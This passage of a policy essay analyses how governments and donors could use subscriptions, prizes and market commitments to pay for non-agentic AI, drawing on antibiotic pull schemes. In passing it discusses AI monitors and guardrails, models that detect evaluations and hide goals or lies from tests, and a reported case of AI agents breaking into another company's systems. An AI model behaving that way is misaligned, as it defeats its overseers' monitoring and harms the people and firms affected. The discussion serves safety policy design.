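Outterson's estimate is close to that of Sertkaya and colleagues when both are valued at launch. Their hypothetical pneumonia drug would break even with a $480 million payment at approval on top of sales worth about $2.2 billion at launch, so the company needs roughly $2.7 billion in all. Outterson's reward is $420 million a year. At the same 11 percent rate of return, ten such payments are worth about $2.5 billion at launch. The two estimates aren't independent, because Outterson worked on both studies.

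No existing subscription comes close to this sum. The table assumes that each contract lasts ten years and that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Payment for one drug | Total over ten years | Share of Outterson's $4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's pilot | About $4 million | 0.1% |
| England's lowest payment | £50 million | 1.5% |
| England's pilot | £100 million | 3% |
| England's highest payment | £200 million | 6% |
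| PASTEUR Act (not in force) | $750 million to $3 billion | 18% to 71% |

England was meant to pay only part of the reward. Hofer and Hampson cite a calculation that splits the cost among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The United Kingdom would pay about £12 million a year for ten years if all the G20 and EU countries took part, and £23 million a year if only the G7 did.

Most of the investors thought that England's payments of £15 million and £20 million were about its fair share, but that £5 million and £10 million were too low. If Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland added money in proportion to their populations, the £10 million would become about £12 million, which would be enough if a wider group of countries than the G7 also paid. If only the G7 paid, the United Kingdom would have to offer its highest payment for every drug. In either case it would have to pay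 for ten years, but the contracts guarantee payment for only three.

### Why countries wait for each other

Once an antibiotic exists, countries that didn't help pay for the research can still benefit from it. Suppose ten similar countries would each gain $100 million a year from a drug that needs a reward of $420 million a year. A country that paid the whole reward alone would spend $420 million to gain $100 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $42 million for the same gain. But a government that expects the other nine to pay can save money by staying out and buying the few courses it needs, for perhaps $5 million. If every government does this, nobody develops the drug.

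When a government pays for antibiotic research, the whole world shares the benefit, so other countries can free-ride. This is less of a problem for supply, because a company can refuse to sell in a country that doesn't pay enough. A government that pays for supply therefore gets most of the benefit itself, which may be why Sweden, Japan and Canada started by paying for access.

Hofer and Hampson interviewed nine people for the Office of Health Economics (OHE) in 2023: four investors with a social mission, two ordinary financial investors and three drug company executives. All agreed that a British scheme alone would not attract investment in new antibiotics. Most said that at least the European Union and the United States would have to join, and a few wanted a wider group of G7 or G20 countries.

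The drug industry's British trade association paid for the study, and people who might receive a subsidy have a reason to ask for a bigger one. Nine interviews are also a small sample. But even England's highest payment covers only about 6 percent of the estimated reward, which supports what the interviewees said.

The investors also wanted countries to agree on which drugs qualify. Suppose three governments each offer a third of the reward a company needs, but one excludes drugs for a particular infection. A company considering a drug for that infection can expect at most two thirds of what it needs, so it may not start.

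The two ordinary financial investors said they wouldn't normally take pull incentives into account. Investors like them typically have to return money within ten years, before most of the payments would arrive. They could still profit, less directly, by selling the company to a buyer who expected the payments. Milestone payments during development would suit them better.

### Rescuing companies and starting research

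A subscription could help a small company with an approved drug to survive. England's highest payment is about $26 million a year, while antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 had median worldwide revenue of $16 million a year. One English contract could therefore more than double a company's income from a typical drug.

There is no good evidence that this has happened. The English pilot paid Pfizer and Shionogi, large companies that didn't need rescuing. The new rules may also exclude the companies that need help most. Respondents to NHS England's consultation warned that small firms might not be able to afford the required stocks, and investors told Hofer and Hampson that firms without revenue could fail the test of financial standing.

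The effect on early research is likely to be much weaker. Ten yearly payments of £20 million, discounted at 11 percent a year, are worth about £118 million when the drug is launched. The prospect of that contract is worth about £92 million to a company awaiting regulatory approval, with an 85 percent chance of success. It is worth only a little over £1 million to a company just starting the pneumonia project, with a 3.3 percent chance of success and 12 years to wait, and less than £500,000 if that company counts on only the three guaranteed years of payments. The expected cost of the project is about $26 million.

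These figures are generous because they assume that the drug earns the highest payment and that the scheme still exists in 12 years. They are consistent with the view of investors, who told Hofer and Hampson that the smaller payments might persuade a company to supply a finished drug to Britain, but not to invest in a new one.

The idea that pull incentives increase research is therefore more untested than disproved for antibiotics. Governments have mostly offered small payments for drugs that already existed, and nobody has yet offered the large, lasting reward that economists recommend. Supporters of a reward for non-agentic AI can't cite antibiotics as a case where pull incentives have worked. They have better evidence from vaccines, where companies ran more trials when they expected higher revenue.

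## How a pull scheme for non-agentic AI could be designed

A funder can pay for a result only if it can describe the result in a contract and find someone who can check it. The fifth premise is that both are possible for non-agentic AI. Checking directly that a system has no goals is very hard. A funder could instead pay for something easier to check, such as a new drug or accurate forecasts, and hope that non-agentic AI supplies it, but AI agents can often supply the same thing.

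### Proposals so far

The Market Shaping Accelerator, a group that designs pull schemes, drew up the $10 billion to $12 billion list that the Center for Global Development put to donors with AI fortunes. As of August 2026, its items ranged from about $12 million for water sensors to as much as $6.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine that works against all variants. None concerned AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI is a bad fit, because the group works mainly on health and climate and has skipped good ideas for other reasons. For example, it never tried to raise $3.5 billion for antivirals because it thought the price was too high, despite an estimated benefit of $1,000 for every dollar spent. Still, a laboratory or a trial can test everything on the list.

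*ai safety prizes*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers which AI safety goals would suit a prize and favours hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips. For example, a funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify such a device in detail and test whether it works.

The post is pessimistic about doing the same for alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. It suggests that a funder could instead offer perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed that someone had done it. This avoids the need for an exact specification, but a company would have to spend its own money for years without knowing what would satisfy the panel.

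Other essays posted online in 2026 propose a safety prize of $100 million or more, an AMC that tops up what AI companies pay for safety tools, and small bounties for results such as reproducing a paper's main finding. A reader of one essay objected that many alignment problems have no robust measure of success, and that where one exists, AI systems may already be able to work on the problem without a prize. The essay's writer replied that a goal can be easy to recognise even if nobody knows how to reach it. Mathematical proofs about software are one example, but nobody can yet prove that a large neural network has no hidden goals.

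In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) suggests a tax credit of, say, 10 percent for customers who use AI models certified as safe. This is a kind of pull incentive, since a developer gains only if its model is certified and customers use it. Arbel also proposes credits for safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act. He concedes that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that simply makes models more capable, but thinks AI companies would have little reason to cheat for a modest subsidy. Evidence from the Orphan Drug Act suggests otherwise, since Yin found that at least a tenth of the trials attributed to it were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway.

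None of these proposals would reward AI specifically for being non-agentic. The four designs below are an attempt to use the same tools to do that.

| What the funder pays for | Who checks | Who might pay | Form of payment | Likeliest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new antibiotic, whatever AI found it | Drug regulators and health agencies | Governments | Yearly subscription | Modify an old drug, or credit a predictor with an agent's discovery |
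| A predictor that answers hidden questions accurately and honestly | An independent testing body | A foundation | Prize that depends on the score | Enter a chatbot or agent as a predictor |
| A guardrail that AI developers buy | Independent testers | Donors, with developers paying part | AMC that tops up the price | Train for the test, or run needless checks |
| Public researchers' access to a scientific model | A panel of scientists | Research agencies | Fixed yearly fee | Ration access, or let the model go out of date |

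### Paying for a new antibiotic

In 2020, researchers at MIT announced that a neural network had helped them find halicin, a molecule that kills several kinds of resistant bacteria. They had trained the network on about 2,300 molecules to predict whether a molecule would stop *E. coli* from growing. People chose which of its suggestions to test and ran the experiments, so the network was non-agentic.

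A funder that wants more non-agentic AI could offer a reward for the drugs it leads to. Regulators already check whether drugs work, so the funder would not need to understand the AI.

Such a reward would still have to be large, because cheaper discovery doesn't increase a drug's sales. Suppose AI supplies, at no cost, a molecule ready for human trials. If the trials cost as much and fail as often as those for the pneumonia drug that Sertkaya and colleagues studied, the company can expect to spend about $25 million on them. The drug has a 9 percent chance of reaching the market, after six and a half years. If it then earns $16 million a year for 20 years, in line with the median for recent antibiotics, the expected value of those sales when the trials begin is only about $6 million.

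AI might also make trials more likely to succeed. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers can't predict how the body will absorb and distribute them. But even if AI could guarantee success, the company would spend about $90 million on trials, in today's money, for sales worth about $65 million. Cheaper discovery would help with an antibiotic that sold much better than the median, which could be profitable, but for a typical antibiotic the missing revenue matters more.

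The larger problem is that the reward would do little to steer developers toward non-agentic AI. If an agent that runs its own experiments, like those Lila Sciences is building, finds a better antibiotic sooner, its owner collects the reward. A funder could require that a non-agentic model make the discovery, but nobody can tell from a molecule how someone found it. A company could have an agent search millions of molecules, run a simple predictor on the best one and credit the predictor. Auditors could ask for laboratory records, but in most projects people, predictors and agents would probably all have played a part.

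A reward for antibiotics may be well worth having for patients' sake, but it would favour non-agentic AI only where non-agentic AI is already the best tool.

### Paying for an accurate predictor

Scientists already run contests for predictive models. In the long-running CASP contest, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold2 performed strongly there. Mahajan and Trefethen describe a similar project, OpenADMET, which will run blinded competitions to predict how drugs move through the body. OpenADMET is one of several projects sharing more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

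A funder could offer a similar prize for a general-purpose predictor. The usual requirement is calibration, which means that of all the events a system gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen. But calibration is not enough. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds, a system that gives every candidate a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between them.

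A scoring rule can reward both calibration and knowledge. One common rule penalises each answer by

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The system that always says 10 percent gets an average penalty of 0.09. Suppose another system can identify 20 candidates out of 100 that include all ten successes. If it gives those 20 a 50 percent chance and the rest zero, its average penalty is only 0.05.

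This rule also rewards honesty, in the narrow sense of reporting what the system's evidence supports. If a system estimates that an event has a 70 percent chance, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for reporting 50 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

A badly designed prize can undo this by rewarding overconfidence. Suppose the funder pays only if the penalty on that one question is below 0.05. The honest answer of 70 percent can never win, because its penalty is 0.09 even if the event happens. An answer of 90 percent wins whenever the event happens, so the developer does better by making the system overconfident. The funder can weaken this effect by asking hundreds of questions, or by paying a little more for each improvement in the score instead of setting a single cut-off. A contest in which only the best entry wins has a similar flaw, because bold guesses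 are more likely to come first.

Some forecasts come true because people believe them, so a prize for accurate public forecasts could encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It would give developers a strong reason to choose a predictor by whether its published forecasts came true, which LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids. The funder could avoid this by asking about things that laboratories have measured but not published, as CASP does, or by keeping forecasts secret until the answer is known. It would also have to limit how often each team could enter, because a team that submits 50 versions and keeps the best is using the hidden answers to choose its predictor.

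Testing for deception is harder than testing for accuracy. If a system lies on one question in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has about a 90 percent chance of missing every lie. The chance may be higher in practice, since Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are becoming able to detect evaluations and change their behaviour in response.

An entrant could also use an agent to produce the answers. The testing body could prevent some of this by running every entry on its own computers, with no internet connection and a fixed limit on computing, so that the entry couldn't consult people or do new experiments. But an entrant could still submit a capable chatbot, and it might well win. The funder would then have paid for good predictions, perhaps from the kind of system it wanted to replace.

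### Guaranteeing a market for guardrails

*ai safety prizes* suggests a test for something much like a guardrail. Researchers train a strong model to misbehave, and entrants must build a supervisor from a weaker model. The supervisor has to flag a minimum share of the strong model's malicious actions while staying within a compute limit.

The specification would also need a limit on false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A guardrail that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would catch nine harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the company would soon switch it off. To raise no more false alarms than real ones, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 110,000.

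An AMC suits a guardrail better than a prize does, since it pays only when developers use the guardrail. For example, donors might add $4 to every $1 a developer pays for a thousand checks, up to a fixed total. Developers would reject one that was too slow or raised too many false alarms, so their purchases would show whether they find it acceptable, which a laboratory test can't.

However, a subsidy for each check would encourage needless checks. The seller could secretly return $2 of its $5 to the developer, which would then make $1 on every thousand checks and have a reason to check even harmless actions. A better contract would pay partly for performance in use. Testers could slip fake harmful actions into a developer's ordinary traffic, without warning the guardrail's maker, and base each payment partly on how many the guardrail caught. DARPA did something similar when it planted flaws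 in software for its AI Cyber Challenge. Fake actions would also be harder to train for than a published test if the testers kept changing them.

The contract should require the guardrail's maker to be independent of the developer buying it. Otherwise a developer could collect the subsidy for monitoring it would have done anyway. Independence wouldn't guarantee that all the subsidised monitoring was additional, because developers might drop their own monitoring once a subsidised alternative appeared.

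Of the four designs, this one probably comes closest to paying for safety itself, and performance is fairly easy to measure. But the guardrail wouldn't have to be non-agentic. An ordinary language model trained to spot bad behaviour could qualify, and would probably be ready first. LawZero itself plans to start by adapting existing models. It is important that a guardrail has no goals, because one with hidden goals might let through the few actions that matter most, and could do so too rarely for planted tests to detect.

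### Subscribing to a scientific model

A government could pay a fixed yearly fee for public researchers to use a model that predicts, say, how proteins interact. The contract would specify the accuracy required on new measurements, the number of researchers with access and their right to publish results. A panel of scientists could score competing models, much as the NHS scores antibiotics.

The closest existing arrangement to a subscription may be the programme described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The programme, launched in May 2026, gives vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology. OpenAI set it up itself, whereas under a subscription the funder would decide what the model had to do and who could use it.

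Copying the antibiotic contract would be a mistake. Health systems want doctors to use new antibiotics sparingly, but a government would want researchers to use a scientific model as much as possible. Suppose the supplier receives a fixed fee of $20 million a year and spends 50 cents on computing to answer each question. It keeps $15 million if researchers ask 10 million questions, but only $5 million if they ask 30 million. It could therefore earn $10 million more by making the service slow or awkward enough to keep researchers to the lower number.

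The contract could prevent this by guaranteeing a minimum capacity, or by adding a per-question payment that covers computing costs. It would also have to be short, because few people would want a ten-year-old AI model, whereas a ten-year guarantee makes sense for an antibiotic. Regularly scoring the model against new data would stop a supplier from updating its commercial version while leaving public researchers with the old one.

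If the funder wants the widest possible use, it could instead pay the developer to publish the model so that any laboratory could run it. That avoids rationing, but the funder could no longer control how people used the model, and anyone could build an agent on top of it. With a subscription, the supplier can at least watch for such use and close the account.

Narrow models are the easiest to buy through a pull scheme, and they already attract some private money. Researchers who need a general-purpose model might instead ask their government to subscribe to an agent.

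### Whether "non-agentic" can be an eligibility rule

All four designs could let an agent or an ordinary chatbot win. A funder that wants to prevent this has to write a rule about which systems may enter. It could base the rule on a system's architecture, training, tools or behaviour in tests.

A rule about architecture might require a system to give only probabilities and to keep no memory between questions, which an inspector could check by reading the code. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want their predictor to have no such memory because it then can't easily carry out a plan that stretches over many questions. But this rule would admit the central part of many of today's agents, the neural network inside an ordinary language model. That network also produces only probabilities, for the next piece of text, and keeps nothing in memory once a conversation is over. Companies turn it into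 an agent by adding a program that stores notes and carries out actions.

Rules about training come much closer to what LawZero means by non-agentic. Developers would have to show that they never rewarded the system for the effects of its answers. Auditors would need the training code and data, as well as records of the versions the developers discarded.

Even then, a simple version of the rule would leave a large loophole. A company could train an agent by rewarding it for results, record a million of its answers and train a new model to predict them. Nobody would have rewarded the new model for the consequences of its answers, but it might have learned the agent's habits. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would reject this because they require neutrally chosen data that presents each answer as a claim somebody made. To check that requirement, auditors would have to trace where the data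 came from, which is a much bigger job than reading the training code. LawZero hasn't yet published a complete method for preparing the data, so auditors would have no exact standard to compare a company's data with.

Restricting tools is simpler. A funder could require that a system be unable to access the internet, run programs or send messages. This limits what the system can do by itself, and the funder can enforce it on its own computers. But the restriction doesn't show whether the system has goals, and a customer can reconnect the tools after the sale. It would also exclude a careful predictor that looks up facts before it answers.

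Behavioural tests are least reliable in the situations that matter most here, though they seem the most direct approach because the public cares about how the system behaves. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, current evaluations often fail when conditions differ from those of the test, when a task involves long interactions and when the system uses tools.

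A workable rule would probably combine a training audit before entry, behavioural tests to catch obvious failures, and contractual limits on tools and on building agents. This would make cheating more expensive, but the reward would also attract more of it. Suppose a prize is worth $500 million and disguising a chatbot as a predictor costs $5 million. Cheating pays if the chance of getting away with it is above 1 percent, so auditors would have to catch more than 99 fakes in 100 to make it unprofitable. The funder could reduce the temptation by paying in instalments over several years or by requiring a deposit that cheats would lose. Both would also make the scheme less attractive to honest developers, particularly small ones.

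It isn't clear who could do the auditing. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already had too little access to AI models and that tighter security would make access harder. Companies can grant access when they have a strong reason to. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from the evaluation groups Redwood Research and METR work at its offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Auditing a whole training run would take longer and would show the auditors some of the developer's most valuable secrets. A developer might agree to that to get the reward, which gives a funder one advantage over a regulator that can't demand access.

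The fifth premise is therefore true of drugs, narrow scientific models and the measured performance of guardrails, but not yet of general-purpose AI without goals. A funder could specify how developers must train such a system, and with enough access it might check that they complied. Whether the resulting system has no goals would still depend on LawZero's theory being right.

### Why governments have used grants

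Governments have so far backed Scientist AI much as they back other early research, by paying for the work. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help LawZero hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada. The two governments could pick a team whose aims they trusted and whose progress they can follow, so neither had to define "non-agentic" in a way that would hold up in a dispute over a prize.

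A prize would also have to be much larger. Suppose the work costs C$300 million, has a 20 percent chance of success, takes five years and leads to no sales. If private investors want a return of 10 percent a year, the smallest prize that would attract them is

C$300 million / (0.20 × 0.62) ≈ C$2.4 billion,

where 0.62 is today's value of a dollar in five years. The government would pay only if the work succeeded. Even so, if it can borrow at 3 percent, the average cost in today's money would be about C$420 million, which is more than the grant. LawZero would find it especially hard to compete for such a prize because, as a nonprofit, it can't sell shares to raise the C$300 million it would need in the meantime.

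*ai safety prizes* argues, on the other side, that donors with AI fortunes may expect their investments to grow very quickly and so prefer to pay later. Waiting saves money only if the donor has investments that the developer's backers can't match, or is more optimistic about the investments than they are. If a donor's shares grow by 30 percent a year, C$130 million of them today would cover the average payment on that C$2.4 billion prize. But the developer's investors could have bought the same shares, so they would want 30 percent a year too. The prize would then have to rise to about C$5.6 billion, and its average cost in today's money would be C$300 million, the same as the grant.

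The post's other argument for waiting is that more advanced AI could help judge the entries later. That may be right for judging accuracy, but to check for hidden goals, the funder would need to trust the AI judge, which raises the same problem.

A government that gives one team a grant for its effort may keep paying after the idea has failed, and may never hear about a better approach elsewhere. It might make sense to fund research and better tests now, then offer a prize or an AMC once somebody can describe the product. Between those stages, the government could make smaller payments for agreed milestones, such as a trained predictor that passes the tests for separating truth from opinion.

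### Who might pay

Money is probably not the main obstacle. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That is close to an earlier estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy and might give away a tenth of it each year.

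The OpenAI Foundation is the largest potential payer. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave only about $41 million in grants that year, but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says it has made $1 billion in new commitments over the past eight months.

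According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing of AI models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba calls for independent institutions to evaluate models and for public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. Funding this work would be useful even if no one offers a prize, and a pull scheme for predictors or guardrails couldn't run without good testers.

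The foundation would be an awkward sponsor of a scheme to draw investment away from agents, because its wealth depends on OpenAI, which sells them. If the scheme lowered the value of its holdings by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion it said it would spend in a year. It has less reason to hesitate over guardrails, since they might help OpenAI sell more. *ai safety prizes* suggests that independent judges and published criteria would help with the suspicion of bias in awarding the money. The foundation's choice of what to reward would still be open to suspicion.

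Governments have no such stake, and Canada and Germany have already shown an interest in Scientist AI. Research agencies are the natural payers for scientific models, as health ministries are for antibiotics. AI companies could contribute to an AMC for guardrails through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund that already has philanthropic backers and an independent administrator, though it supports research rather than buying finished products. A recent $10 million funding call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA also pays for research in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes the call's purpose as filling gaps that market forces will leave in the safety of interacting agents.

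A pull scheme needs a payer that will still have the money when somebody succeeds. A promise backed by AI shares might be worth much less after a fall in the market, and TNW points out that such a fall would also cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies. A donor could protect the reward by selling enough shares at the start to cover it in full and placing the cash in trust, as the donors to the pneumococcal AMC did with the World Bank. The Center for Global Development's proposed "AMC bank" could do the same job, but nobody has yet decided who would host it.

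## What the evidence predicts for AI investment

Even a well-run reward for non-agentic AI might not make the public safer. Investors could fund non-agentic AI as a side project while still funding agents as before, or agent developers could use whatever the reward produced. The sixth premise is that the new investment would draw effort away from agents rather than help develop them. Nobody has tried such a scheme, so any forecast must rely on data from medicine and theory from the economics of energy and labour.

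### A worked estimate

In medicine, Filson and colleagues put the elasticity of innovation at 0.25 to 1.5. Applying this range to AI also requires the current revenue of agentic and non-agentic AI. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in May. If about half of the combined total comes from agents, agentic AI earns roughly $50 billion a year. Nobody has published a total for non-agentic AI, so this estimate assumes $500 million a year, mostly from narrow scientific models.

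Suppose a funder pays its reward over ten years. A $1 billion reward then adds $100 million a year to the revenue of non-agentic AI, and a $10 billion reward adds $1 billion. Multiplying the elasticity by the percentage increase works only for small changes, so for large ones the formula is

research after / research before = (revenue after / revenue before)^elasticity.

The $10 billion reward triples revenue, from $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. With an elasticity of 0.25, research grows by 32 percent (3^0.25 = 1.32). With an elasticity of 1.5, it grows to 5.2 times its old level.

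To see the effect on the overall mix, suppose research on each kind of AI is now proportional to its revenue. Non-agentic AI then starts with 1 percent of all AI research.

| Reward over ten years | Elasticity | Growth in non-agentic research | Non-agentic share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.25 | 5% | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 31% | 1.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.25 | 32% | 1.3% |
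| $10 billion | 1.5 | 420% | 4.9% |

The larger reward could transform the small field of non-agentic AI and still leave more than 95 percent of research focused on agents. One billion dollars a year is only 2 percent of agent revenue, and spending it on agents would raise agent research by 0.5 to 3 percent. Growth in agents could also undo the shift. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, and if agent research doubled, non-agentic AI's share would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

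The 420 percent figure is probably too high. If developers now spend $500 million a year on non-agentic research, the figure implies that they would spend another $2.1 billion a year to win $1 billion. Investors wouldn't fund that for long unless they also expected new customers.

General-purpose AI without goals has almost no revenue, so it is more useful to estimate the response to a reward in dollars than in percentages. Finkelstein found that vaccine companies spent about 6 cents more on research for each additional dollar of expected revenue. At that rate, a $1 billion reward would bring about $60 million of research, though it could bring as much as $1 billion if competitors together spent as much as the reward trying to win it. The lower figure is less than a third of what Canada and Germany have offered LawZero directly.

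If the elasticity were 1.5, a funder would need about $38 billion over ten years to bring non-agentic AI to 20 percent of research. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula gives a sum larger than the world economy, which mostly shows that the formula is unreliable so far from today's market.

### Why AI may respond differently from drugs

A patent stops rivals from selling the same molecule, but it protects an AI developer much less. A rival that can query a predictor can train a cheaper model on its answers. Developers may therefore respond less to expected sales than drug companies do, which would weaken an AMC more than a prize for the first success.

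Drug companies also need a regulator's approval for each new product. This limits relabelling, though some companies still relabelled drugs under the Orphan Drug Act. AI companies face no similar check and could quickly present an existing chatbot as a predictor. Research might therefore appear to respond strongly to a pull incentive even if little of it was new.

Shorter development times help the funder because a reward is worth more to developers when they can earn it sooner. If a predictor took two years to build, compared with 12 for an antibiotic, the same reward would be worth almost three times as much to the predictor's developer at the start of the work, assuming an 11 percent annual return.

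Predictors and agents also use the same chips and many of the same researchers. An AI company can therefore easily start building predictors, but the reward has to compete with what the company could earn by running agents on those chips. A reward is most likely to slow agents down through this competition for chips, because while chips are scarce, each one used to train a predictor is unavailable for an agent. The effect would be small, however, since a $10 billion reward is about 1 percent of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing.

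AI companies would therefore probably respond faster than drug companies, but with a larger share of relabelled work. Neither difference would much narrow the gap between $500 million and $50 billion.

### Clean and dirty technology

Economists have studied a similar problem in energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use a clean input, a dirty one or both. Each year, scientists choose whether to improve the machines that make the clean input or those that make the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds gets a one-year patent, so research tends to go where an improvement would earn the most.

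Two effects guide that choice. The market-size effect favours the input that people use more of, while the price effect favours the more expensive one. When the inputs are close substitutes, the market-size effect is usually stronger. An improvement that earned 1 percent of a market's sales would earn $500 million in the assumed market for agents but only $5 million in the assumed market for non-agentic AI.

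The lead then grows by itself. If a success doubles a machine's quality and one scientist in ten succeeds each year, average quality grows by 10 percent a year in the sector that attracts every scientist. The other sector doesn't improve, so the ratio of the two sectors' average quality almost doubles in seven years. If the government delays, it will therefore have to support the clean technology for longer while it catches up.

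If the two inputs are close enough substitutes, the support can be temporary, because once clean technology is good enough, scientists choose to work on it without help. If they are weaker substitutes, the support has to be permanent. If they are complements, which people use together, only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

The best policy in the model combines a tax on the dirty input with subsidies for clean research. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidies change what scientists work on. A government could use the tax alone to do both, but the tax would have to be so high that it damaged the economy unnecessarily. Subsidies alone can also prevent disaster if the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, but they reduce pollution less in the meantime.

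A pull incentive would subsidise non-agentic AI without taxing agentic AI. Whether that could be enough depends on how easily customers can replace one with the other. Stored renewable electricity is a close substitute for electricity from coal because it runs the same machines. An AI that explains why deliveries are late is a poorer substitute for one that rebooks the lorries, since someone still has to do the rebooking. If that is typical, non-agentic AI needs lasting support, because a single prize won't permanently change the direction of research.

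There is evidence that prices change what people invent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as higher energy prices. In these cases the harmful input became more expensive, so the evidence supports a tax on AI agents more directly than a reward for non-agentic AI.

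### Steering AI for workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could guide AI towards raising the demand for labour. They find that steering does more good when the social safety net works badly. As AI makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering rises up to a threshold and then falls. Beyond that threshold, governments should rely more on redistribution.

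In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz explain that a company left alone keeps changing its technology until a further change would add nothing to output. A tax on that change makes it stop earlier, so society gives up some output to help workers. In a hypothetical example, a company's output is 100 − (*x* − 10)², where *x* is how much it automates. The company would choose *x* = 10. Steering it to 9 reduces output by 1 unit, while steering it to 5 reduces output by 25. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) therefore include the output lost by moving away from the most productive technology in the planner's decision.

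The theory is about wages and doesn't show that non-agentic AI is safer. It does suggest that steering is most useful when a government has no better way to reach its goal. If governments could limit the harm from agents directly, they would have less reason to pay for an alternative.

The two aims also partly overlap. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article by Korinek, contrasts assistants that guide workers with autonomous vehicles that replace drivers, and suggests lower taxes on labour. Suppose a dispatcher costs a freight company $60,000 a year, including $10,000 in tax, and an agent that does the same job costs $55,000. The company saves money by buying the agent, even though the dispatcher costs society only $50,000. Removing the tax would help AI that advises people, and nobody would have to define "non-agentic". The overlap is only partial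 because a very good predictor could replace analysts too.

### The case against steering

In *AI*, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) argues that governments know too little to steer AI well. It notes that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964. EIG also points to the automatic telephone switches that AT&T introduced in the 1930s. They put many women operators out of work, and some never recovered, but they led to the digital switches behind modern telecommunications. If the government had protected the operators' jobs, it might have delayed these later advances.

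EIG's second worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. AI companies know far more about their systems than officials do, and a vague goal makes their influence harder to notice.

These are better arguments against banning agents than against rewarding an alternative, since a reward leaves companies free to keep building agents. EIG itself accepts research grants and subsidies, on the grounds that officials who award them don't try to predict how a technology will affect the demand for labour. But a reward meant to change the mix of AI depends on predicting that non-agentic AI will stay non-agentic and replace something worse. Capture is also a risk, because AI companies would probably help define "non-agentic".

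In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu takes a position between critics of steering and supporters of a larger government role. He assumes that competing companies and scientists are best at finding new methods, but that the market can push technology in the wrong direction. Pull incentives fit this view well because the funder chooses the goal and leaves the method to competitors, though they still fail if the funder chooses the wrong goal.

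### How better predictors make better agents

AI companies already invest heavily in prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI mostly harnesses a predictor trained on a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always had to choose among ten equally likely options would have a perplexity of 10. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means a better predictor.

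In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own systems that the models had not seen in training. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If these figures are in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

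The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), a forum user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may simply have caught up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test data were limited and that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Either way, OpenAI, a leading agent company, had strong commercial reasons to build a better predictor and did so without a prize. A reward for better prediction in general would therefore mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway.

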